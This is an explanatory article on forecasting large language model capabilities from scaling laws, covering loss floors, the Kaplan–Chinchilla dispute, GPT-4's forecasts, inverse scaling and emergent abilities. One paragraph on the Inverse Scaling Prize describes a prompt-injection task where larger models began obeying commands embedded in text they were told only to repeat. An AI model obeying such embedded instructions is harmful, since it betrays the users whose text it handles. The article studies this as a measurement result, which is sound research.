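# Forecasting what a large AI model will be able to do before it is trained: track record and failures

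## What is predicted before training, and how the error is measured

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for every word or word piece that could come next. The largest models cost so much to train that a developer usually gets one attempt. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud et al., 2022) gives this as the reason for working out the settings of a large training run in advance. The standard method is to train a series of small models by one recipe, fit a curve called a scaling law to their results, and extend the curve to the size of the planned model. Developers use scaling laws to choose between designs and decide how much to spend. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (Van Adrichem, Bailey et al., 2026) adds a safety use, which is predicting the scale at which models will acquire dangerous capabilities.

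### The basic quantities

Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training. The network processes a large body of text and, at each position, assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens (words or word pieces). An optimization procedure then adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Chinchilla, which Hoffmann and colleagues trained at DeepMind, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Post-training is everything a developer does to the model afterwards. For example, a freshly pretrained model may continue a question with more questions, so developers train it further on instructions paired with good answers.

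The pretraining loss measures how poorly a pretrained model predicts text that the developer kept out of training. It is the average of −ln p over the tokens in that text, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. A token contributes 0.69 if p is 0.5 and 4.6 if p is 0.01. A loss of 2.0 is equivalent to choosing among e^2, or about seven, equally likely tokens. That number of tokens is the perplexity, so the loss is also called log-perplexity. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, treats the two measures as equivalent.

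*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) notes that the constants in its laws depend on the vocabulary and on how text is split into tokens, so a fair comparison of losses requires testing every model on the same text. OpenAI's recently published loss record meets this condition, because the company scored 13 of its models on one fixed set of its own code (Cotra and Denain, 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*).

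Training compute is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) in a training run. Kaplan and colleagues estimated it at six operations per parameter per token, with two to compute the prediction and four to work out the adjustments to the parameters. Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so by this estimate its training took about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP. A benchmark score is the share of a fixed set of questions or tasks that a model gets right. Chinchilla averaged 67.5% on MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions.

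### A law for the loss

The simplest useful scaling law relates the loss to compute alone:

L = E + A·C^(−α)

L is the loss, and C is the training compute. E is the floor, the loss that would remain even with unlimited compute because no predictor can be certain what a writer will put next. A sets the size of the gap between L and E, and the exponent α sets how fast that gap closes as compute grows. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026) says that leading labs rely almost exclusively on one-variable laws of this kind to project the results of their largest runs.

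Suppose, for example, that the floor is 1.5, and that models trained with 10^20 and 10^21 FLOP reach losses of 2.5 and 2.3. The excess over the floor falls from 1.0 to 0.8, so each tenfold increase in compute removes a fifth of it (α is about 0.097). The excess would then be 0.64 at 10^22 FLOP and 0.512 at 10^23, so the law predicts a loss of about 2.01 at 10^23 FLOP.

A good deal in that calculation hangs on the floor, which nobody observes. The developer has two measured losses, and the 1.5 is an estimate. Other floors are compatible with exactly the same two measurements:

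| Assumed floor | Loss at 10^20 FLOP | Loss at 10^21 FLOP | Prediction for 10^23 | Prediction for 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no floor) | 2.5 | 2.3 | 1.95 | 1.52 |
| 1.3 | 2.5 | 2.3 | 1.99 | 1.70 |
| 1.5 | 2.5 | 2.3 | 2.01 | 1.76 |
| 1.7 | 2.5 | 2.3 | 2.04 | 1.84 |

The choice of floor hardly matters when extrapolating a hundredfold beyond the data, but it matters more than anything else at a hundred-thousandfold. Training more small models helps less than one might hope. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted the same kind of law to several independent samples of runs, all on models of 4 to 34 million parameters. The curves agreed near the data but diverged farther out, because each sample gave a different floor. Estimates of the floor stay unreliable until the loss begins to level off.

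Bigger models do not remove the problem either. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their runs and estimated the loss floor at 1.69. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) partially reconstructed the same data, questioned the published confidence intervals and estimated the floor at 1.82. Kaplan and colleagues used no floor, though they conceded that the loss must flatten out before it reaches zero.

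### Model size against data

A law in compute (C) alone assumes that every model uses its compute well, and the two founding papers reached different conclusions about how to do that. The same compute can train a large model on little text or a smaller one on more. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that the best model size grows as C^0.73, so most of any extra compute should go into size. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted results from more than 400 models, partly with a law that has separate terms for parameters N and tokens D (L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β), and found that size and data should grow about equally, each roughly as C^0.5. They then trained Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, but with a quarter of the parameters and over four times the text. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tests.

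Hoffmann and colleagues suspected the learning-rate schedule, the plan by which the adjustments to the parameters shrink over a run. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, checked this with over 900 training runs. They first imitated the older setup and got an exponent of 0.84 on one dataset, close to the 0.88 that Kaplan and colleagues had found before correcting for batch size. Then they removed the suspected causes one at a time:

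- Counting the operations in the network's last layer, which the older study had left out, brought the exponent down to 0.71.
- Shortening the warmup, an opening phase of reduced learning rates that had swallowed much of the small models' training, brought it to 0.60.
- Fitting the learning-rate schedule to each run moved it only to 0.57.
- Tuning the optimizer's settings for each model size, with no decay in the learning rate at all, gave 0.50.

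The originally suspected cause therefore explains little of the error. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached a compatible answer by calculation. They started from Hoffmann and colleagues' law, left out the embedding parameters (the tables that turn tokens into numbers) as the older study had done, and considered only the small model sizes used in that study. This gave an apparent exponent between 0.74 and 0.78. Both accounts trace the error to small models, where the uncounted parts are a large share of the total and poor settings do the most damage.

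The resulting rule, about 20 tokens per parameter, only minimizes the loss for a given training budget. Developers often train far past this ratio on purpose because, as the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, a small model trained for longer is cheaper to run. The optimal ratio is also unsettled. Videau and colleagues fitted both Hoffmann and colleagues' law and a variant in which model size and data interact. At the compute of today's largest models, the two laws give ratios that differ by a factor of a hundred.

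### Loss, score and capability

Before a model is trained, a forecaster can predict how well it will predict text (for example, a loss of 2.01 on held-out text), how it will score on a fixed test (solving 60% of the problems in a programming benchmark), or what it will be able to do in the world (breaking into a company's network without help). A forecaster can be right about one of these and badly wrong about another.

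Van Adrichem and colleagues call loss an imperfect proxy because models with lower loss do not reliably perform better on tasks. Lourie and colleagues argue that models with equal loss have equal capabilities, even across different architectures, as long as the pretraining data stay the same. If that is right, a developer can use loss to pick the better of two designs trained on the same data. But the developer still could not tell from this claim which capabilities a model with a loss of 2.01 will have, and the claim no longer applies when developers change the data, which they often do.

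A benchmark score is also an incomplete measure of real-world ability. Test questions are usually short and self-contained and have a known answer, whereas breaking into a real network takes many steps that depend on one another, and the defenders may react. The model also goes through post-training between the forecast and release. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, caution that post-training can change scores and that their formulas, fitted to pretrained models, may need extending to cover it.

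Forecasters predict a benchmark score either directly, by extrapolating it from training compute, or in two steps, by first predicting a loss from compute and then converting that loss into a score. Meta used the two-step method for Llama 3.

### Judging a forecast

The extrapolation factor measures how far a forecast extends beyond the models it was fitted to. It is the compute of the predicted model divided by the compute of the largest model in the fit. In the invented example it is 10^23 / 10^21, or 100. Some authors divide parameter counts instead, which makes the same extrapolation look smaller. If a developer scales parameters and data in equal proportion, compute grows with the square of the parameter count, so a tenfold increase in parameters is a hundredfold increase in compute.

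Errors tend to grow with the gap in size between the predicted model and the smaller models used to predict it. In *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2025) predicted the loss of OPT-175B, a model with 175 billion parameters, from smaller models in its family and took part of the scaling law from other models. The error was 15% when they extrapolated from 30 billion parameters, 25% from 13 billion and 37% from 8.7 billion.

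A short extrapolation does not guarantee a small error. For benchmark scores, error is naturally measured in percentage points. Van Adrichem and colleagues looked at a model trained with 10^23 FLOP that scored 25.9% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. A standard direct forecast from models trained with at most 10^20 FLOP was too low by 13 points, about half the true score. Adding models of up to 10^22 FLOP cut the extrapolation factor from 1,000 to 10 but reduced the error only to 12 points. Nearly all of the smaller models had scored close to zero, and such scores give almost no information about when performance will start to rise.

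Errors in predicted loss are usually given as percentages, which make them look small. Suppose the model predicted to reach a loss of 2.01 at 10^23 FLOP reaches only 2.03, which is 1% worse. The same curve predicts a loss of 2.03 at 6.7 × 10^22 FLOP, a third less compute. If the model reaches only 2.09, which is 4% worse, the curve predicts that loss at 2.2 × 10^22 FLOP, nearly four-fifths less compute. These differences are large because more compute reduces only the part of the loss above the floor, here 0.51 of the 2.01, and reduces it slowly.

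Choshen and colleagues estimated more than 1,000 scaling laws from 485 published models and concluded that an error of 4% is typically the best one can expect. Repeating the same training run from a different random starting point can by itself shift results by up to 3.5%. Forecasts can be more accurate within a carefully controlled family of models. Videau and colleagues trained their models with one well-tuned recipe and report errors below 1% for some held-out runs. A forecast should at least be more accurate than assuming that the large model will be no better than the best small one, which misses by 14% in the invented example.

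All of these measures differ from how closely a curve fits the points already on the chart. To reassure readers, papers most often cite R², the share of the variation in the data that a curve accounts for. But when Porian and colleagues reproduced the older, mistaken rule for model size, its R² was 0.999, slightly higher than the corrected rule's 0.997.

In the most extreme case, van Adrichem and colleagues fitted a two-parameter curve to the scores of the two smallest Qwen2.5 models on AIME, a mathematics competition. A curve with two parameters can match two points almost perfectly, but this one predicted a score near 100% for the 32-billion-parameter model, which actually scored 12%.

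Krajewski and colleagues have some evidence that simpler curves forecast better, though not always. They fitted direct forecasts to runs of up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP and checked them on runs up to 6.7 times larger. A flexible curve with six adjustable constants matched the known points more closely than a power law with two (R² of 0.993 against 0.986), but its average error on the larger models was higher, at 2.0 points against 1.5. The difference is small, and each curve was more accurate on six of the twelve benchmarks.

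Videau and colleagues fitted Hoffmann and colleagues' law to their own grid of runs with an R² of 0.992, but its predictions for three runs at about ten times the grid's highest compute were off by 5.2% on average. Adding one constant to the law cut that error to 0.7%, but barely helped on a second set of runs. A developer can find out which curve to trust only by testing the curves on models outside the fit, because neither a close fit nor a simple formula is a reliable guide.

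Such a test can still understate the forecast's error. The comparisons above are backtests, in which the forecaster uses only the smaller models but the results for the larger ones already exist. Backtests are cheap to run, and anyone can repeat them with different cutoffs. But the forecaster can, even without bad intent, keep the formula, benchmarks and exclusions that happened to work. For example, Krajewski and colleagues left out of their power-law fits all runs that scored less than five points above chance. This is sensible because such scores are noisy, but it is one of many choices they could have made.

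A preregistered forecast, which the forecaster publishes or time-stamps before the result exists, removes this freedom, and the open project Marin has begun to preregister forecasts. Chinchilla is an intermediate case. One of Hoffmann and colleagues' three methods used runs of at most 3 × 10^21 FLOP to estimate the best model size for a budget nearly 200 times larger, and they trained Chinchilla to test the prediction. However, they tested whether a smaller model would beat a bigger one, not a predicted value for its loss or score, and they published the prediction and the outcome together.

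## GPT-4: predicted loss and coding scores, and a trend that reversed

OpenAI made quantitative forecasts of GPT-4's loss and coding ability, and published both with the results in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (March 2023). OpenAI said that nobody can tune a training run of that size by trial and error, so it built training methods that behave the same way at small and large scale, and used the forecasts to check that they did. The same report includes a task on which a forecast extending the trend from smaller models would have been badly wrong.

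### The loss forecast

To predict GPT-4's loss, OpenAI fitted the one-variable law in compute described earlier, L(C) = aC^b + c, where c is the floor and b is negative. The fit used models trained by the same method with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, an extrapolation factor of at least 10,000. OpenAI measured the loss on its internal code, which it had kept out of the training data.

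A prediction that far out depends heavily on the floor. An accurate forecast therefore suggests that OpenAI estimated the floor well and that its small and large runs followed the same recipe.

OpenAI wrote that the scaling law predicted GPT-4's final loss "with high accuracy" and printed a chart on which GPT-4 falls on the fitted line, but it gave no figure for the error. The chart shows compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's, and the company withheld the model's size, training compute and data. Outsiders therefore cannot refit the curve or work out how much compute the remaining error corresponds to.

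OpenAI made this prediction shortly after the training run started, without using any partial results from it. The forecast was a fair test of the method, but it came too late to inform the decision to start the run.

### The coding forecast

HumanEval is a benchmark of 164 short programming problems. The model writes a Python function for each, and automatic tests check whether the function works. A model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that pass. OpenAI extrapolated from models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, using this law:

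−E_P[log(pass rate(C))] = α·C^(−k)

E_P is the average over a set P of problems, and α and k are positive constants. The left-hand side has the same form as the pretraining loss, but it uses the model's chance of solving a problem rather than the probability it assigns to the correct token. The left-hand side falls toward zero as the chance of solving each problem approaches 1.

OpenAI justified the formula only by reporting that it fits approximately, but logarithms are a good choice because they make small models' results useful even on problems those models nearly always fail. If a small model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts and a larger one solves it once in a hundred, the gain is less than one percentage point and barely changes an ordinary average. On a logarithmic scale, it counts as much as a rise from 10% to 100%.

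For example, suppose the average of −ln(pass rate) is 4.0 for a model trained with a ten-thousandth of the planned compute and 3.2 for one trained with a thousandth. Each tenfold increase in compute lowers the average by a fifth, so the law predicts 1.64 for the full-sized model. That corresponds to a typical (geometric mean) pass rate of 19%, compared with 4% for the larger of the two small models.

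The method fails when a model never solves a problem, because zero has no logarithm. OpenAI therefore restricted the law to problems that every model in the fit solved at least once in a large number of attempts. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six buckets by how well smaller models did on them. Grouping problems helps because performance on a single problem occasionally gets worse with scale. Sorting them by difficulty also keeps the hardest problems from dominating the average, since their logarithms are by far the largest in magnitude.

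OpenAI charted only the third-easiest bucket, where it called the predictions very accurate. It wrote that predictions for the other five were almost as accurate, with the main exception of the easiest bucket, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted. The report doesn't give the size or cause of that shortfall. One possible cause is that the formula doesn't include a minimum failure rate. Its predicted pass rates on easy problems soon get close to 100%, and a few ambiguously worded problems would be enough to keep a real model below that.

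Even a perfect forecast of the mean log pass rate would not have predicted the benchmark score. For example, a model that solves each of two problems half the time has the same mean log pass rate as one that always solves the first and solves the second a quarter of the time, but the first model's average score is 50% and the second's is 62.5%. GPT-4 scored 67.0% on HumanEval, against 48.1% for GPT-3.5, and the "GPT-4 Technical Report" contains no forecast of GPT-4's score.

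The 15 omitted problems are a more serious gap. OpenAI hypothesized that the law holds for them too, but could not test this because it could not measure the small models' pass rates. For safety, the most important question is often when a model will first do something that no smaller model can. The law only works when smaller models already succeed occasionally, so it is little help in predicting abilities that seem to appear abruptly with scale.

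OpenAI said it registered the coding predictions before training finished, using only information available before training began. This is better than a backtest, but the company published the predictions together with the results, so readers cannot verify the dates or tell whether it made other forecasts that failed.

### Hindsight Neglect and the Inverse Scaling Prize

OpenAI acknowledged in the same section that "certain capabilities remain hard to predict", and gave the example of a task called Hindsight Neglect. The prompt contains ten solved examples, each describing a bet and its outcome, with the correct answer to whether the person was right to take it. In all ten, the person won only if the bet was a good one. The final question breaks this pattern. In one version, David has a 94% chance of losing $50 and a 6% chance of earning $5, plays, and earns the $5. He was wrong to take the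 bet, since it would lose him $46.70 on average, but a model that has learned from the examples to judge bets by their outcomes will answer that he was right.

Accuracy fell across three sizes of GPT-3 and again with GPT-3.5, but GPT-4 scored 100%. A forecast that extended the earlier trend would have predicted a further fall.

The task came from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest for tasks on which larger models do worse. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023), who ran the contest, described it in *Inverse Scaling*. Contestants submitted at least 300 examples of a task, results for GPT-3 models of several sizes, and an argument for why the task mattered. The organizers then tested the submissions on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind, so that a task could not win merely because of a quirk of GPT-3. They also paid crowd workers to check a sample of the answers, because larger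 models would also do worse on questions with the wrong answers marked correct. The workers agreed with the marked answers at least 98% of the time on every winning task.

Eleven of the 99 submissions won prizes, all third prizes of $5,000. The organizers awarded none of the larger prizes, partly because many of the tasks did not show convincingly that the failure would matter in the real world. Because the organizers sought tasks on which scores fell as models grew, the contest showed that such tasks exist but gives little evidence of how common they are. It also favored tasks on which the models of the day happened to be near their lowest scores, and some of those scores were likely to recover.

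Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, tested Google's PaLM models on the 11 tasks. The largest PaLM model has 540 billion parameters and was trained with about five times the compute of any model in the contest. As the models got larger, accuracy fell and then rose on six tasks, a pattern called U-shaped scaling. It rose throughout on one task and kept falling on the other four. The table gives PaLM's accuracy in percent on the six U-shaped tasks and on Redefine, one of the four where accuracy kept falling.

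| Task | What the model has to do | 1B parameters | 8B | 62B | 540B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindsight Neglect | Judge a bet by its odds instead of its outcome | 46.7 | 20.0 | 44.8 | 88.3 |
| Sig Figs | Round to significant figures instead of decimal places | 40.8 | 37.8 | 26.8 | 59.9 |
| Modus Tollens | Accept a valid argument from "if p then q" and "not q" | 100.0 | 0.0 | 57.7 | 76.0 |
| Resisting Correction | Repeat a sentence without fixing its mistakes | 92.6 | 72.8 | 76.7 | 82.7 |
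| Memo Trap | Give a famous quotation a different ending | 54.6 | 33.5 | 31.0 | 40.2 |
| NeQA | Answer a question that contains "not" | 43.7 | 46.3 | 29.0 | 40.0 |
| Redefine | Use a new meaning given to a familiar symbol | 71.5 | 64.7 | 56.7 | 44.1 |

The term "U-shaped" fits some of these tasks only loosely, since the largest model beat the smallest on just two of the six, Hindsight Neglect and Sig Figs. The smallest model's 100% on Modus Tollens isn't evidence of logical skill, because the correct answer to every question in that set is "yes", and a model that always answers "yes" gets full marks.

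Wei and colleagues suggested, but did not test, that each task contains an easier task that resembles it, such as checking whether the bettor won. On this account, small models can do neither task and guess, medium-sized models can do only the easier one and so give confidently wrong answers, and the largest models can do what the question asks. This explanation fits Hindsight Neglect well, but forecasters can't use it to predict the scale at which a trend will reverse. McKenzie and colleagues wrote that they knew of no way to predict that.

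Performance can also improve with scale and then decline. In the contest's Prompt Injection task, the model must repeat or capitalize sentences and ignore any commands inside them. Performance improved up to about 10^21 FLOP of training compute, as models became able to copy the sentences, and then declined as they began to obey the commands.

Scores depended on the prompt as well as on model size. Wei and colleagues added one solved example to the prompt for the four tasks on which scores had still been falling as models grew. Scores on all four then either stayed flat or fell and rose again with model size. On a task that asked which new fact would help answer a question, the largest PaLM model's score rose from 36.7% to 83.4% when the example also showed step-by-step reasoning. A forecast of a score therefore needs to specify how the model will be prompted.

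OpenAI's choice of example looks selective. It privately sent McKenzie and colleagues GPT-4's results on five other prize tasks, but its technical report shows only Hindsight Neglect. GPT-4 did well on three of the five and had mixed results on a fourth. On the fifth, Memo Trap, it scored below chance and below every GPT-3 model. McKenzie and colleagues also doubted that GPT-4 belongs on the same curve as its predecessors, and could not tell whether the version tested was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a form of post-training. Some of the jump to 100% may have come from changes other than scale.

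Later work suggests that such reversals can occur within ordinary benchmarks without showing up in the overall score. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, sorted questions by difficulty, much as OpenAI had sorted programming problems. Scores on hard questions first fell and later rose, while scores on easy ones rose, dipped and then improved steadily. The two patterns at first canceled out, so the overall score stayed flat until scores on the easy questions began to improve again.

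Inverse scaling still occurs in newer models. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) identifies 115 problems, out of 1,485 from five standard benchmarks, on which larger models did worse. The models included Llama versions of up to 405 billion parameters. Some such problems would appear by chance in any set that large, but the rate ranged from 3.9% on science and mathematics questions to 11.3% on a set of yes-or-no questions. *On the Limits of Scale* (2026) covers models that take images as well as text, and lists 13 subtasks on which a larger model did worse than a smaller one from the same family in at least three of four families. This is weaker evidence than a steady decline, because a family counts even if only one pair of its models shows the reversal.

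### What OpenAI has disclosed since

In 2023 OpenAI wrote that it planned to register predictions for a range of capabilities before training its large models, and hoped other developers would do the same. Its later disclosures show only part of how its forecasting has gone. According to Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5*, the GPT-4.5 team relied more on loss on held-out internal code than on public benchmarks, because benchmark questions had increasingly appeared in training data. The loss record OpenAI published in November 2026 contains measured losses, which do not show what the company had expected.

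Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in his essay *An Alien Mind* (2026) that the company works hard at making testable predictions, but that its large training runs are experiments and "we are sometimes surprised by their results". He does not say there which results were surprising or how far off the predictions were.

Pachocki also expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.7 on OpenAI's current test set, where GPT-4's loss is about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). He names no task or score, so it is hard to see what result would prove this wrong. The AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky responded to the loss record by saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss (quoted in Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026). The GPT-4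 forecasts don't contradict him, because OpenAI predicted the loss and the coding results separately, each from compute, and published no rule for deriving one from the other.

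## Abilities that appear abruptly with scale

On some benchmarks, every small model scores at chance but a larger one does much better. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They concluded that nobody can predict such an ability just by extrapolating from the smaller models. If every model so far has scored at chance, a forecaster can't tell from those scores whether the next one will do much better or also score at chance.

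"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" gives the example of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. GPT-3 models scored close to zero on these problems across several orders of magnitude of training compute, until the 13-billion-parameter version, trained with about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, did clearly better. Google's LaMDA models showed a similar jump, but at about 10^23 FLOP. A forecaster who used GPT-3's threshold to predict LaMDA's would have underestimated the compute needed by a factor of about five.

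When performance stays flat as models grow, experts can also conclude that scale won't help. On Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, neither GPT-3 nor Chinchilla beat chance, even with around 5 × 10^23 FLOP of training compute. GPT-3's developers suspected that the model's design was the problem and suggested trying one that reads text in both directions. PaLM, trained with 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, later beat chance without that change.

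Compute alone does not determine when an ability appears. Wei and colleagues list 14 tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, on which a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters scored above chance while larger LaMDA and GPT-3 models, trained with more compute, did not. They suggested better training data as one possible reason. A threshold measured in FLOP therefore applies only to a particular training recipe, and a developer who improves the recipe may get the ability with less compute.

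### Whether the scoring rule creates the jump

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps come from how researchers score answers. Suppose a correct answer is ten tokens long, a model gets each token right independently with probability p, and the answer counts only if all ten are right. The expected score is then p^10.

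| Chance of getting each token right | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.7 | 3 | 3% |
| 0.8 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 60% |

Raising per-token accuracy from 0.5 to 0.7 adds only three points to the score, while the smaller increase from 0.8 to 0.95 adds 49. At 0.5, the model would solve about one problem in a thousand, so on a test with only 100 questions it would usually score exactly zero.

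The same reasoning helps to explain OpenAI's law for coding problems. For a ten-token answer, −ln(score) is ten times the loss per token, so if that loss falls as a power of model size, −ln(score) does too. OpenAI's formula has this form, with compute in place of model size. The derivation is only approximate, because a model that gets one digit of a sum wrong is more likely to get the next one wrong too.

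Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether abrupt jumps in ability depend on how answers are scored, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition on four models from the GPT-3 family. Scores jumped with model size when an answer had to be entirely correct, but performance improved smoothly when they counted wrong tokens in the same outputs. With a larger set of test questions, even the smallest model did better than chance.

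"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" examined the jumps that an earlier researcher had identified in BIG-Bench and found more than 92% of them under just two scoring rules, exact match and multiple-choice accuracy. The strength of this evidence depends on how many BIG-Bench tasks use those rules. Perhaps more convincingly, the paper also produced a jump deliberately. It took a family of image-compressing networks whose reconstruction error fell smoothly with size, and an ability seemed to appear abruptly when the networks were scored by how many images they reconstructed with an error below a cutoff.

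The paper claims only that some published examples of abrupt gains are products of the scoring, not that language models never acquire abilities abruptly. Much of the forecaster's problem remains. The strict score is often the one that matters, because someone who wants a correct sum has no use for one with a single wrong digit. And knowing that an underlying measure improves smoothly isn't enough to predict the scale at which the strict score will jump. Wei and colleagues had already found that on six BIG-Bench tasks the loss on the correct answers improved while the scores stayed flat, but they could not tell from this at what scale the scores would rise.

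### Why multiple-choice scores resist prediction

The answer to a multiple-choice question may be a single letter, so the ten-token argument can't explain a jump there. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo looked at multiple-choice tasks where LaMDA's accuracy had jumped, and found that the jump disappeared when they used the Brier score, the squared gap between the model's probabilities and the right answer. This suggested that a continuous measure might be enough to make such benchmarks predictable, but a follow-up paper found that it isn't.

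Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, studied five families of open models with up to 13 billion parameters. For each question in a range of multiple-choice benchmarks, they calculated how strongly the result correlated with training compute within a family. A correlation of 1 means that more compute always went with a better result. They repeated this at each stage of the calculation that turns a model's output into a score. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, it went as follows:

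1. The starting point is the log-probability of the right answer, among everything the model could write next. The pretraining loss averages the same kind of quantity. On about 90% of the questions, the correlation with compute was above 0.75.
2. The evaluator then divides the probability of the right answer by the total probability of all the listed options. This gives the right answer's share. Only about 40% of the questions still had a correlation above 0.75.
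3. Finally, the model gets 1 if the right answer has the largest share and 0 if it does not. The correlations weakened again.

Part of the last drop is unavoidable because a result that can only be 0 or 1 can't follow compute closely, even when models get a question wrong up to some size and right beyond it. The drop at the second step is more revealing because the share is still a continuous number. The difference is that the result now depends on the wrong options as well.

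For example, suppose a small model gives the right answer a probability of 0.02 and each of three wrong answers 0.01. The right answer has 40% of the total, more than any other option, so the model scores 1. A larger model gives the right answer 0.10, five times as much, but it gives one plausible wrong answer 0.14 and the other two 0.005 each. The right answer's share is still 40%, but the model scores 0 because one wrong answer is more probable.

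In the real data, the probabilities of right and wrong options tended to rise together as compute grew, perhaps because larger models are better at recognizing plausible answers. But at any given probability for the right answer, the probability of the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude. Averaging over many questions doesn't remove the problem. When probability moves from one wrong option to another, the score changes only if one of them was close to overtaking the right answer, so there is no reason for the changes to cancel out. A forecaster would have to predict the probability of every wrong option on every question. Schaeffer and colleagues think this might be possible but left it to future work.

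Switching to the Brier score barely helped, because it also depends on the probabilities the model assigns to wrong answers. So a measure can produce a smoother curve without being much easier to predict. But the correlations are for single questions and do not show how many whole benchmarks behave irregularly.

### Jumps that remain under continuous scoring

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) compared benchmark scores with pretraining loss instead of compute. They trained more than 30 models, from 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on one mixture of English and Chinese text and tested them on 12 benchmarks. On eight of these, scores improved steadily as the loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, a Chinese exam benchmark called C-Eval, and the GSM8K math problems in both languages), scores stayed at chance until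 the loss fell to about 2.2 and then began to climb. Models of different sizes started to improve at the same loss.

They then rescored MMLU and C-Eval with continuous measures, and the threshold remained. The Brier score, where lower is better, did improve before the threshold, but it got no better than 0.75 until the loss fell to 2.2. On a question with four options, a model that gives each option 25% scores 0.75, while one that puts all its probability on a random guess averages 1.5. A model can therefore halve its score just by becoming less sure of its guesses, without knowing any more answers.

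This is compatible with the finding that the log-probability of the right answer improves steadily. The right answer can become more probable while its share of the four options' combined probability stays at 25%, as long as the probability of the wrong options grows at the same rate.

A known threshold would let developers work out when a model will cross it, because they can forecast loss fairly well. However, Du and colleagues found theirs by watching models cross it. Their figure of 2.2 also doesn't apply to other developers' models, because the losses are not directly comparable. Du and colleagues add that there may be no further thresholds at larger scales.

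Random variation between training runs is another source of jumps. Most scaling studies train one model of each size, which hides how much the result depends on the random seed, the number that fixes a model's starting parameters and the order of its training data. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 seeds at each size. At many sizes the runs fell into two clusters, one that handled the longer numbers well and one that mostly failed. With the same training setup, performance could rise smoothly or abruptly with size, depending on the seed.

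As the models grew, the share of successful runs increased gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success. Suppose the chance of success is 20%, 50% and 80% at three successive sizes. A developer who trains one model of each size can easily see two failures followed by a success, and will conclude that the ability appeared suddenly at the third size.

The two clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues measured the highest loss on any token of the answer, so all-or-nothing scoring did not cause them. No single-layer model learned the task at any width they tried. When they added layers, successful runs first appeared quite suddenly at three layers, well before most runs succeeded.

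Training a large language model hundreds of times is too expensive, so for a more realistic test the researchers took Qwen2.5 models, reset the weights of the last attention layer and the output layer to random values, and continued training on a mixture containing 10% MMLU questions. They repeated this 80 times for each model. With 500 million parameters, some runs scored close to 0% on MMLU because they never learned to answer in the required format, while others scored 25% (chance) or higher. With 1.5 billion parameters, all 80 runs scored around chance or better. The runs also fell into clusters by their loss on MMLU answers, but not by their training loss.

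Repairing a damaged model differs from training one from scratch, and the split here was largely about answer format. But if full-sized runs do behave this way, the forecast for a single expensive run should give the probability of success and the score if it succeeds. Even with an accurate loss forecast, the developer would not know which of the two outcomes to expect.

### Three attempts to see a jump coming

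A forecaster can try to detect progress in models that score at chance, either by making the task easier or by measuring performance more finely. Researchers have tried fine-tuning the models, sampling many answers and giving hints. All three methods require a task that someone has already chosen and can grade, so they can't be used to predict an ability that nobody thought to test.

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, trained small models further on examples of the task itself. The fine-tuned models began to beat chance at a higher pretraining loss than models that only saw a few examples in the prompt, and more training examples moved the starting point further toward weaker models. They described this with a formula:

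E(D) = k·(log D)^α + c

E is the loss at which scores start to rise after fine-tuning on D examples, and k, α and c are fitted constants. Researchers make the forecast by extending the curve down to the few examples in an ordinary prompt. For example, if α is 1 and scores start to rise at a loss of 2.4 after 5,000 examples and 2.3 after 500, each tenfold cut in examples lowers that loss by 0.1. A model with five examples in its prompt should then begin to beat chance at a loss of about 2.1.

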